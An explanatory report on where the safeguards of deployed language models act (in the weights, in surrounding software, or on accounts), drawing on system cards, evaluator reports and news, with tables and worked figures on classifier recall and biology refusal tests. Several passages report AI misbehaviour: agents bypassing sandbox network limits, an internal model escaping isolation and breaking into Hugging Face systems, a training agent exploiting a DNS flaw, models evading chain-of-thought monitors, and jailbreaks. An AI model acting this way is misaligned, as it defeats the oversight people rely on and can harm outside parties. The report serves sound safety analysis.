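# Where the safeguards of deployed language models act, in the model or around it

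## The points at which a safeguard can act

A large language model is a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text to write a reply to whatever text it receives. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. Most people use them to draft letters, write software or look things up. A few want help breaking into computers, planning an attack or making a weapon, and some turn to a chatbot when they are at risk of hurting themselves. Providers respond by training their models to decline certain requests, filtering questions and answers, monitoring accounts and writing rules. These are all safeguards, a term that covers any measure a model's provider, or a business that builds a product on the model, uses to prevent, limit or respond to harm.

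Safeguards fall into three groups according to where they act. A model-level safeguard lies in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A system-level safeguard lies in the software that runs the model, such as a filter on requests or a limit on which tools the model may use. An account-level safeguard acts on a user or customer over time, through monitoring of past use, request limits, bans or reports to the police.

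The industry usually sorts safeguards by function rather than by place. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an association of large AI developers, groups them into limiting what a model knows, shaping how it behaves, detecting misuse, controlling access, and helping outsiders defend themselves. Sorting by place is cruder but makes it easier to tell who could remove a safeguard. Anthropic's September 2026 releases, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, show how much can depend on what surrounds a model. Their *System Card* (2026) describes them as configurations of a single model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, which is on general sale, has extra safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

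Researchers disagree about how much the model itself can do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that safety is not a property of a model; the Berkman Klein Center's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) quotes their comparison of a model nobody can misuse to a computer nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argued that some interventions make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) describe a similar split. They observe that safety engineers judge a self-driving car on particular roads, at particular speeds and in particular weather, while work on large language models mostly looks at the model apart from any one use. The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is more useful for working out why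 a particular harm happened, because it doesn't rule out the model or its surroundings before someone has examined the steps that led to the harm.

### From sign-up to effect

Suppose a new user of a chatbot that can run code asks it to find a way into a hospital's payroll server. The user may be a thief or a tester whom the hospital pays to find its weak spots, and either would type much the same words.

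At sign-up, the user accepts the usage policy, the provider's written rules on permitted use. The provider learns a little about the user, perhaps an e-mail address and a payment card, but can ask for more. Under trusted access, a customer who proves identity and purpose gets looser safeguards, which can greatly change the model's answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates a security flaw by using it) under standard safeguards, and 92% under the programme for vetted defenders.

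The provider's earliest safeguard is its choice of training data. It can remove documents on weapons or attack methods so that the model never learns from them. The Frontier Model Forum lists several drawbacks: defenders and vaccine researchers use the same knowledge, the model may infer what is missing from harmless material, and a user can paste the removed information into the conversation.

When the request comes in, the software puts a system prompt in front of it, containing standing instructions from the provider or the business that runs the product. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) recommends writing explicit refusal rules there. The system prompt is added outside the model, but it is only text that the model reads, so it works only as well as the model has been trained to follow it.

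A request classifier, a separate model that scores text for a kind of harm, may also read the message and can trigger a block or a review. To limit the compute needed to check every message, OpenAI uses two models. A fast one decides whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model examines the conversations that the first one flags. A patient thief could try to get around this by splitting a request into questions that any administrator might ask, such as which versions of a server program have known flaws or how payroll systems usually store passwords.

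As a model processes text, it produces activations, the intermediate numbers in its calculation. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the words. It takes little computation to run, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that it may detect a problem even when both the question and the answer look harmless, though developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of a model. On Astra, a suspicious pattern pauses the answer on its way to the user while a separate check assesses whether the content is harmful. The system then blocks the answer or lets it continue. A probe reads the model's activations but doesn't change its weights, so it belongs with the system-level safeguards.

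Refusal training shapes the answer itself by teaching a model to decline certain requests. A newer form of training teaches it to give safe completions, which are answers that help as far as is safe. Asked about the payroll server, a model trained this way might explain how hospitals protect such machines without giving a working attack. The weakness of such training is that it changes the model's behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place. Users look for jailbreaks, which are wordings that get the model to give a forbidden answer. Anyone who can train the model further can do more damage. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo the safety training.

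An answer classifier reads what the model has written, so it can catch a dangerous reply to a harmless-looking question. For images, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes one check on everything that goes into the image generator and another on the finished image before the user sees it. If a text answer appears on screen as the model writes it, however, a classifier that fires halfway through is too late to keep the first half from the user.

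This chatbot can also run code, so its output may include actions. Tool permissions determine which programs, files and networks the model may use and when a person has to approve a step. A sandbox confines whatever the model runs to a sealed-off environment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for enforcing such limits with mechanisms outside the model, because natural-language instructions are ambiguous and a model's interpretation of them is not a sound basis for deciding what it may do. It also describes agents (models that carry out tasks through tools) that bypassed their sandboxes' network restrictions through a shared software registry, in a setting where some model-level safeguards were off.

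Some checks run alongside the model's actions without delaying them. Astra has a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions, and can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes.

### After the answer has gone

Once the thief has the code and runs it on another machine, no filter can retrieve it, but the provider can still act on the account. A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given time, whatever their content, so it only slows the user down. Account monitoring compares what a user does now with what the same user did before. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that one message can seem harmless while a pattern within or across conversations does not. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards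 with our customers* makes the same point about cyberattacks, where the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts.

Comparing interactions requires stored data. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a help page on the company's most capable models, says requests and answers are stored for at least 30 days by default. Many business customers don't want their data stored, and providers sell them zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no content after processing a request. OpenAI's *Your data* says this keeps customer content out of the logs used for abuse monitoring, and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* acknowledges that the safety systems compatible with it have judged each interaction individually. OpenAI was previewing a way to find patterns across interactions without letting its staff read them. Anthropic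 lets the customer hold the data and receive the flags, so the customer also decides what to do next.

A provider may also be unable to identify someone who reaches its model through another company's app, because it may know only that company. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page for developers, asks them to attach a stable, anonymised identifier for each end user so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation. The identifier is optional, and developers must themselves stop a blocked person from opening a new account.

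According to the same page, OpenAI can immediately delay an answer while it runs more checks, but it is slower to remove access. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning by e-mail, and loses access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. In ChatGPT, automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context. If they find that the user broke a serious rule, OpenAI bans the user, who can appeal. OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

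The safeguards along this route differ a good deal in reach and speed. Here, a safeguard "sees" data if the data reach it, even if it does nothing with them.

| Safeguard | Group | What it can see | How soon it acts | What it can do | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Model | No request, only training text | Before release | Leave gaps in the model's knowledge | The provider; anyone who can train the model further |
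| Refusal training, safe completions | Model | The current conversation | As the model answers | Decline, or help in part | The provider; anyone who can train the model further |
| System prompt | System | The current conversation | As the model answers | Steer the model towards declining | The provider or the business that wrote it |
| Request classifier | System | One message or the conversation so far | Before or during the answer | Block, switch to a weaker model, send for review | Whoever runs the model |
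| Activation probe | System | The model's internal activity in one conversation | During the answer | Pause the answer, trigger another check | Whoever runs the model |
| Answer classifier | System | The answer, often with the request | During the answer or just after | Block or cut off | Whoever runs the model |
| Tool permissions, sandbox | System | The attempted action, seldom its purpose | Before the action | Deny, confine, ask a person | Whoever runs the tools, often a customer |
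| Rate limit | Account | The number of requests from an account | On reaching the cap | Slow | The provider |
| Account monitoring | Account | An account's history; several accounts if the provider can link them | Seconds to weeks | Flag, tighten other safeguards | The provider; in part a customer with zero data retention |
| Ban | Account | What monitoring and reviewers have found | After detection, often after review | End access | The provider, for instance on appeal |
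| Report to authorities | Account | What reviewers have found | After review | Alert people who can act offline | The provider, by not sending it |
| Usage policy | Written rules behind all three groups | Nothing | Only through other safeguards | Give grounds for a block or ban | The provider |

Safeguards in one group can also affect those in another. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the model refuses more cyber requests from accounts assessed as higher risk. The account assessment therefore determines which refusal boundary trained into the weights applies. This interaction also matters when interpreting test results. OpenAI runs its main refusal tests on Astra without the system-level safeguards, so the scores measure the model alone and give little indication of what a user of the finished product could obtain.

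### Why a usage policy prevents nothing by itself

A thief can accept a usage policy that forbids breaking into computers and still ask the model for help doing it. The policy then affects what happens only if the breach is detected and a person or program acts on it. A policy may deter people who would rather keep to the terms, but it doesn't stop those who have already decided to break them, and they are the people most safeguards exist for.

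Anthropic's terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but in June 2026 the company added a technical restriction on requests about building frontier language models. Anthropic explained in the system card for Claude Fable 5, as a reader quoted it in a Hacker News thread titled *System Card*, that enforcing the ban this way avoided helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Under the restriction, Claude was to give worse answers without telling users. The ban itself stayed the same, but after an outcry over how it was enforced, Anthropic replaced the hidden restriction within days with an open switch to a weaker model, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

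Policies are still useful, because a provider has to define what is forbidden before it can train a model to refuse it, label examples for a classifier or justify a ban. But a statement that a use is "prohibited under our policies" is not evidence that any safeguard was in place to prevent it.

### Recall, false alarms and rare harm

A classifier's recall is the share of harmful items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags by mistake. Because harmful requests are rare, most of the classifier's alarms can be false even when both rates look excellent.

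If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, a million requests include 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 of the harmful requests and 9,999 of the harmless ones. It classifies about 99% of all requests correctly, yet it flags about 111 harmless requests for each harmful one. To flag only one harmless request for each harmful one at the same recall, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%.

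The usual remedy is to run a second check on the flagged requests. If it has the same two rates as the first, it keeps 81 of the 90 harmful requests and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones, so nearly half of the requests still flagged are harmful. Overall recall falls from 90% to 81%, and these figures hold only if the two checks make their mistakes on different requests.

The ratio of 111 innocent people to one guilty one limits what a provider can reasonably do in response to a flag. Delaying the innocent people for a few seconds to stop the guilty one may be acceptable, but banning them or sending their names to the police would not be. This is a good reason for harsher measures to wait for human review, although the harm can happen during the review.

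Anthropic's biology filter is an example of a provider accepting more false alarms to get higher recall. The company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Flagged questions went to a less capable model, which reduced the harm from false alarms but did not eliminate it. Understanding AI's author set off the filter by asking "What is protein?" Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that had cut such diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic said it had verified that the new version would still generally fire on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no figure for recall. Outsiders can therefore measure the benefit to users but must rely on Anthropic's word about how much of that research the filter still catches.

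### Four questions for any case

The sequence of steps from a person's or model's first action to an injury is a harm pathway, and a step on it at which a safeguard could act is an intervention point. Four questions apply at each one:

1. Was there a safeguard at this step?
2. Could it see a sign of danger?
3. Could it act before the harm?
4. Did it act?

Each question about a safeguard needs different evidence. A provider's documents, if written before the event, can establish whether the safeguard existed. Whether it could detect anything depends on which data reached it, and whether it could act in time depends on the hour-by-hour order of events. Only a record, such as a log, a ban notice or a test result, can show whether it worked. A lawsuit's claim that a filter failed and a company's claim that one would have worked both remain unproven until such a record supports them.

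Suppose the thief splits the hospital job into six ordinary questions, asks them from two accounts over three days, and breaks in on the fourth. The request classifier checks all six questions, but none shows any sign of danger. Account monitoring could find the pattern if the company has kept the data and linked the two accounts. If monitoring flags the accounts on the third day but a reviewer doesn't open the file until the eighth, the ban comes four days after the break-in.

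## What providers say they run, and where each measure acts

Providers publish three main kinds of document about their safeguards: system cards, framework documents and usage policies. A system card comes out with a new model and describes the provider's tests and the protections it added. In a framework document, the provider names the dangerous abilities it watches for and commits to certain steps if a model acquires them. Providers write all three kinds themselves, so the documents are better evidence that a safeguard exists than that it works.

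Companies already separate the model from its surroundings in much this way. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers a programming model, distinguishes model-level measures from product-level ones. The model-level measures include training against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or e-mail for the model to follow. OpenAI's framework document of May 2026 describes many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, as best handled at system level.

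*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes five practices among leading developers. Two act on the model: filtering its training data and training it further afterwards. Monitoring and access control act at deployment, and include both filtering single messages and banning accounts. The fifth practice, testing before release, does not itself stop attackers, but the results can lead a company to strengthen the other safeguards or withhold the model.

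Many developers have also promised to stop work under certain conditions. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compared their frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include some form of internal and external oversight, and a commitment to halt development if a worrying ability appears before the company has safeguards for it. These are promises about what a company will do later. METR notes that each policy takes its own approach to risk.

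### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company uses different safeguards during a model's training, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. A Japanese press account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists the four layers that OpenAI combines. Alignment means training the model to behave as its developers intend. Isolation limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. Blocking safeguards check requests and actions and stop the dangerous ones. Monitoring detects abnormal behaviour and alerts people who can step in. Alignment is the only layer in the model's weights, and the other three act at system level, except for monitoring that follows accounts.

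During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. The model has not finished its safety training, and it takes enormous numbers of actions that no person checks individually. Experiments can also be larger than anything an ordinary customer runs. In one, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

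OpenAI trains its models on a cluster that is cut off from the internet. Each job runs in a sandbox inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the job from the real one. OpenAI rebuilt its research systems this way after an internal model escaped its isolation during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out, so that staff can find gaps in the isolation.

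At least one gap remained. On 20 September an agent in training got past its isolation by using a flaw in the settings of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes after that. OpenAI stopped the work two and a half hours later, so most of the delay came after a person had started checking. The company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

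OpenAI has since described a central switch, called Control Room, that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works in the software that runs the models, so researchers don't have to write a stop function into each experiment. If Control Room goes down, frontier research models stop. The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide to give the order.

At the next stage, OpenAI's employees use the model for their everyday work. It can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, so isolation provides much less protection. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model evades security restrictions, and replays records of past work in its programming tool, Codex, to see how the new model behaves. The classifiers against cyber and biological misuse have the same settings as in the public product. Staff who use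 Codex must generally turn on Auto-Review, which judges potentially risky actions and sends them back to the user.

Such tests can miss a lot. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on a task for a long time. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. This is a reasonable use of an internal trial, provided the company can survive the failures.

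After public release, OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact. AI agents and human reviewers search for users involved in cyberattacks or biological weapons work, for models that overstep their instructions, and for distillation, the copying of a model by training another on its answers. They can collect evidence across several accounts. OpenAI therefore relies heavily at this stage on the safeguard it trusts least during research. By then the model has finished its safety training and passed more tests, and whether this reliance is justified depends on how informative those tests are.

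### The GPT-6.2 system card

The day before that account appeared, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a long chapter on safeguards. It begins with threat modelling, which means working out who might cause harm and how, then covers safety training, resistance to jailbreaks, real-time safeguards, protection against distillation and the security of OpenAI's own systems. A model copied through distillation would run outside OpenAI's filters and bans, so distillation is a safety concern as well as a commercial one.

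OpenAI describes the safeguards on the two models as its strongest yet, and both models reach the top category of cyber capability in its framework. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter writer's close reading of the card, picks out less favorable findings, including that the models had become easier to jailbreak and that OpenAI adjusted the point at which they refuse high-risk requests. According to the same reading, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was in a test. In some tests it was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

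Mowshowitz concludes that this kind of monitoring has, or will soon have, little value where it matters most, though he grants that monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The evidence on the earlier GPT-6 Astra supports a narrower worry. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors, but mostly in tests that told it to, and it was also less likely than its predecessor to break security restrictions overall. The trend is still awkward for OpenAI, whose plan uses monitoring at every stage.

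The loss of jailbreak resistance also shows how a test of the finished product can miss a weak layer. SecureBio, which evaluates models for biological risk, tested versions of the new model with different safeguards switched off. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version without system-level classifiers rarely refused one set of dangerous requests, while every version with the full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI corrected the model after SecureBio reported the problem.

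### Where the measures act, and which have figures

A safeguard may cover only part of a company's range. When OpenAI added the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, it gave them the previous generation's safeguards because it judged them less capable than GPT-6 Astra. Astra's coverage depends on how a customer connects. OpenAI does not run its monitor for unauthorised actions on one older programming interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. On a newer interface, some requests carry no lasting identifier. The monitor still checks them and can send an alert, but it cannot link them into one history or pause the conversation automatically.

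OpenAI's "safety context" combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI calls it a system-level safeguard, but the table below lists it as account-level because it follows a user over time. The table covers OpenAI and Anthropic, and either company may have measures that it doesn't list.

| Measure | Provider | Where it acts | Published figure for how well it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse or answer safely | OpenAI | Model | Yes: GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks |
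| Training against prompt injection | OpenAI | Model | Yes: GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks in an internal test |
| Topic classifiers followed by a reasoning model | OpenAI | System | Yes: results for the whole chain on a set of hard cases |
| Monitor for unauthorised actions | OpenAI | System | Timings for one escape during research; for the public product, a warning that it can miss harm or act late |
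| Central stop for research models | OpenAI | System | Yes: output stops within 35 seconds of an order |
| Blocklists and matching against known illegal files | OpenAI | System | None in the company's October 2025 overview |
| Safety context across conversations | OpenAI | Account | Yes: tests on conversations about self-harm and violence |
| Account reviews, restrictions and bans | OpenAI | Account | None in the GPT-6 Astra card's description of enforcement |
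| Trusted access for security work | OpenAI | Account | Yes, for how far it loosens the model's answers |
| Biology classifier | Anthropic | System | Partly: 85% fewer diversions to a weaker model, with no recall |
| Storage of requests and answers for at least 30 days | Anthropic | Account | None applies: it supplies data to other safeguards |
| Delayed or withheld release | Both | Before outside users reach the model | None applies |

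Of these measures, only the model-level ones would still be in place if anyone could download the model's weights and run it themselves, and the developer would have no user account to ban.

The gap between GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate and the 59% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, probably overstates the improvement. Automated attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that low scores for those models were to be expected. Astra's high score is more credible because OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, to check that Astra had not simply learned to resist its training attacks.

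OpenAI's figures for its misuse monitor come from examples that experts checked. Some are borderline cases from real traffic, some come from the company's investigators, and others are artificial examples of behaviour that OpenAI has not seen in use. A set like this is good for finding weaknesses, but it can't be used to measure the monitor's recall across all ChatGPT traffic, because nobody knows how many harmful requests that traffic contains.

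OpenAI also reports trying to break the whole arrangement. One measured part of its automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a chip widely used for AI, counting only the computing used by the model under attack. The searchers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which ordinary attackers can't. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private testing firms, which could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria for severity. Those criteria require an attack to get past the policy and leave the model able to do useful work, so the result doesn't rule out lesser jailbreaks.

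### Usage policies and the bans that enforce them

A usage policy usually describes what a person intends, but a classifier can only process what the person types. OpenAI partly makes up for this by using discretion. Its policies prohibit malicious activity in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and it may also act against work with both good and bad uses if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together.

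A ban is the harshest of several possible responses. OpenAI can also monitor an account more closely, block a wider range of its requests, cut off advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or suggest that the user apply for trusted access. It calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" because automated systems may flag people doing valuable defensive work. Under the milder measures, a wrongly flagged security researcher loses some answers for a time but keeps the account.

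OpenAI's filters are also stricter than the model's training in some areas. They block large-scale searches for software flaws by users outside the trusted access programme, even where the model might have helped. Because the filters set this limit, the company can change it for a verified customer without retraining the model. But what a given user can do then depends on classifier settings that the usage policy does not show.

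Companies publish some enforcement totals. An OpenAI overview from October 2025 lists public reports on enforcement actions and work with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American body that receives reports of child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, the page that collects its system cards, links to transparency reports on content moderation, child safety and data requests. OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, also lists a community safety report dated 30 October 2026.

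Totals like these measure activity rather than effectiveness. A company that bans 1,000 accounts has done well if 1,100 were abusive and badly if 100,000 were, but it would publish the same number in both cases. A rise from one half-year to the next could come from more abuse, a better detector or a lower threshold for banning. One person may hold several of the banned accounts, and some of the owners may have done nothing wrong. Readers also can't tell from a ban count whether the company acted before or after someone was hurt.

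Reports to a child-protection body can also be triggered without the language model having produced anything harmful. If a user uploads a known illegal image, the provider may detect it through hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list. Such reports may be very useful to the police, but they are little help in measuring how well a provider prevents its model from causing harm unless the provider separates uploads from attempts to generate new material.

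### Rate limits as capacity

In its publications, OpenAI treats usage limits mainly as a way to share computing power. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an arrangement in which a smaller version of the model handled users' remaining questions after they reached the limit. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promotes the new models' shorter outputs as a way to get more done within the same limits.

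A company that sets such a cap by cost will raise it when computing becomes cheaper or a customer pays more, though neither change makes the customer less dangerous. OpenAI's restrictions on high-risk accounts instead narrow what the account can obtain, so they can affect even a single request.

### Keeping a model back

Withholding a model protects the public from every misuse of it, including misuse nobody has thought to test for, but it also denies the model to everyone with a good use for it. Companies have mostly withheld models temporarily, while they fixed a problem.

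After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold until 28 August 2026. It also delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections against cyber misuse and unauthorised actions. When the model came out in September, OpenAI at first limited the model's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The company expected the safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it wanted them to in the long run.

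Later that month Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

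In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. OpenAI had shelved a model because of the model's own behaviour, whereas Anthropic was waiting for improvements to the system around its models. A company in that position could in principle resume releases without changing its models' weights.

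Neither decision protects against what a model does inside the company. 日本時事新聞 reports that the main model in the July incident was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a stricter release rule would have made no difference to Hugging Face. OpenAI's pause on internal access to its long-running model acted closer to where that kind of danger arises.

### Two attempts to catalogue the field

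Safeguards are hard to compare across companies because the documents describing them use different terms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) extracted 831 proposed measures for reducing AI risk from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. Its team built a set of categories from four of the documents, tested it on others and revised it over three rounds. The final version has four broad categories and 23 narrower ones, and 815 of the measures (98%) fit into it.

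The largest broad category, with 295 measures, covers how an organisation runs, tests and monitors its systems. Among the narrower categories, testing and auditing had the most measures, with 127, followed by risk management with 125. Monitoring after release had only 50. The team highlighted how rarely the documents mentioned model alignment, which it considered fundamental to preventing catastrophe.

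These numbers describe recommendations from the 13 documents, which include a Californian bill, a draft European code of practice, government guidance and several academic papers. The team warns that how often a measure appears may not reflect its importance or how widely companies have adopted it. The term "risk management" is so broad that a company could do almost anything about a risk and claim to be practising it. Many measures also came without a statement of the risk they were meant to reduce, so they are hard to match to a particular harm.

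The team had hoped to have AI assistants do much of the extraction. But the assistants missed measures, merged separate ones and occasionally invented some, so people went back through the sources by hand.

The *LLM Safety Mechanisms Explorer* is an interactive website based on what providers document about their models. It maps techniques to providers, to six phases of development and to outside standards. One program searches the documents for passages that resemble a description of a known technique, and a second checks whether the passage implies that the provider uses it. A version of Claude then extracts and verifies the links. The site uses live data files, so its counts change as the collection grows.

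A "high" confidence rating on the site means the checking program scored the match between passage and technique above 85%. It doesn't measure whether the technique works, so a provider could earn one by clearly describing a useless filter and would get no rating for an excellent filter it never described. The project's author is still labelling documents by hand to tune the matching. The site is also linking entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, to the techniques that proved insufficient, where it can identify them. These links would be more useful than another count of techniques, though incident reports often lack the detail needed to tell which safeguard failed.

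### What providers disclose least

GPT-6 Astra's system card has the least evidence on enforcement against accounts. OpenAI reports refusal rates to a tenth of a percentage point, with margins of error, but does not give its enforcement thresholds, the share of bans that were mistaken or the usual time between a flag and a decision.

OpenAI has a fair reason to keep the thresholds private, because a patient attacker could stay just below them. That reason applies much less to error rates and delays. A company could publish the share of bans it reverses on appeal, or how many hours a reviewer typically takes to open a flagged account, without revealing how to avoid being flagged. OpenAI published how many minutes it took to detect the agent that escaped in September and how many hours it took to stop it. Comparable timings for dangerous users would help outsiders judge whether account monitoring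 can act before harm occurs.

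## Biological weapons: refusals and filters tested separately

AI companies guard against biological weapons more heavily than against any other misuse. They may train a model to refuse requests for help with such weapons, run classifiers on the question and the answer, and probe the model's activations. OpenAI also reserves its specialised biology model for vetted customers. These safeguards act only on the early steps, when someone is looking for knowledge or advice. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, do difficult laboratory work and release the weapon, and companies that sell custom DNA screen their orders.

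The main published studies of these safeguards record no attack or injury that a language model helped to cause. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's filters as a way to reduce the danger "once these risks become substantial". The concern is based on how models perform in tests. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6%. A high score doesn't mean that a novice could use the answers. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that this earlier model found a way past some DNA screening systems, but that the method would be inconvenient for an attacker in practice.

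The absence of a recorded attack does not prove that the safeguards prevented one. Perhaps few people have tried, or those who tried failed at the laboratory work. The same people can also use open-weight models, on which nobody can enforce filters, so the commercial filters are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Tests can show whether a filter would catch a dangerous request, but not how often real attackers have made one.

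### One model under several settings

SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before its public release. OpenAI supplied several versions built on the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). Some had the full safeguards of the public product. Others ran without the biology classifiers, so any refusal had to come from the model itself. A "railfree" version had neither the classifiers nor the model-level biology safeguards.

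One of SecureBio's tests measures whether an AI agent can get around the screening of DNA orders. The railfree version scored 69.8% on it, so the ability was there for the safeguards to withhold. The share of requests refused depended on the version:

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Model-level safeguards | Biology classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree | Off | Off | 0% |
| Early version, classifiers off | On | Off | 2.1% |
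| Updated version, classifiers off | On | Off | 100% |
| Three versions with production safeguards | On | On | 100% |

Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request on this test with the classifiers off. In some cases where the early GPT-6.2 Astra didn't refuse, it replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and kept helping. That resembles a safe completion, and on many subjects it would be a good one, but SecureBio objected that a user could apply the same help to the dangerous material.

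SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The public never had the weak version. Anyone who tested only the finished product would have recorded 100% both before and after the correction, because the filters blocked every request regardless of what the model would have done. Even an error message saying that the filter blocked the request doesn't show whether the model would have refused it.

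If the model refuses a share *r* of requests and the filters independently block a share *c*, the share that gets through is (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*). When *c* is 1, nothing gets through whatever the value of *r*, so the test can't show how often the model refuses. If someone finds a wording that lowers *c* to 0.9, about 9.8% of requests get through with the early version's *r* of 0.021, and none do with an *r* of 1. The two safeguards may not be independent, however, since a wording that fools the filters may also fool the model.

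The 2.1% comes from one task, so the early version may still have refused other biology requests. The recovery to 100% doesn't show how OpenAI achieved it. OpenAI could have used more training or a firmer instruction in the system prompt, which would be easier to remove.

Other evaluators have run into the same difficulty. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that refusals of hazardous prompts by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% within three months because of a new block in the API, the interface through which other software reaches the model. Someone comparing only the refusal rates might have concluded that Google had retrained Gemini. LatchBio, a biology software company, tested 16 combinations of models and agent software in *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*. API blocks were so common that they left only a small sample of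 decisions by the models themselves, and the models missed many of the concealed threats in that sample.

LatchBio found that the refusals of xAI's Grok 4.6 came mainly from the model itself, while the other models LatchBio analysed relied overwhelmingly on outside moderation. Two products could therefore get the same refusal score but behave very differently with the filters switched off.

### From a written list to a working filter

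Anthropic has published the most about how such filters work. Sharma and colleagues start with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Their example for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual safety training then writes questions and answers of both kinds. Software translates and rephrases them and adds known jailbreaks, so that the filter learns to recognise the subject under different wordings. Harmless material from outside contractors helps reduce false alarms. If a new danger appears, the company can edit the list and generate new examples.

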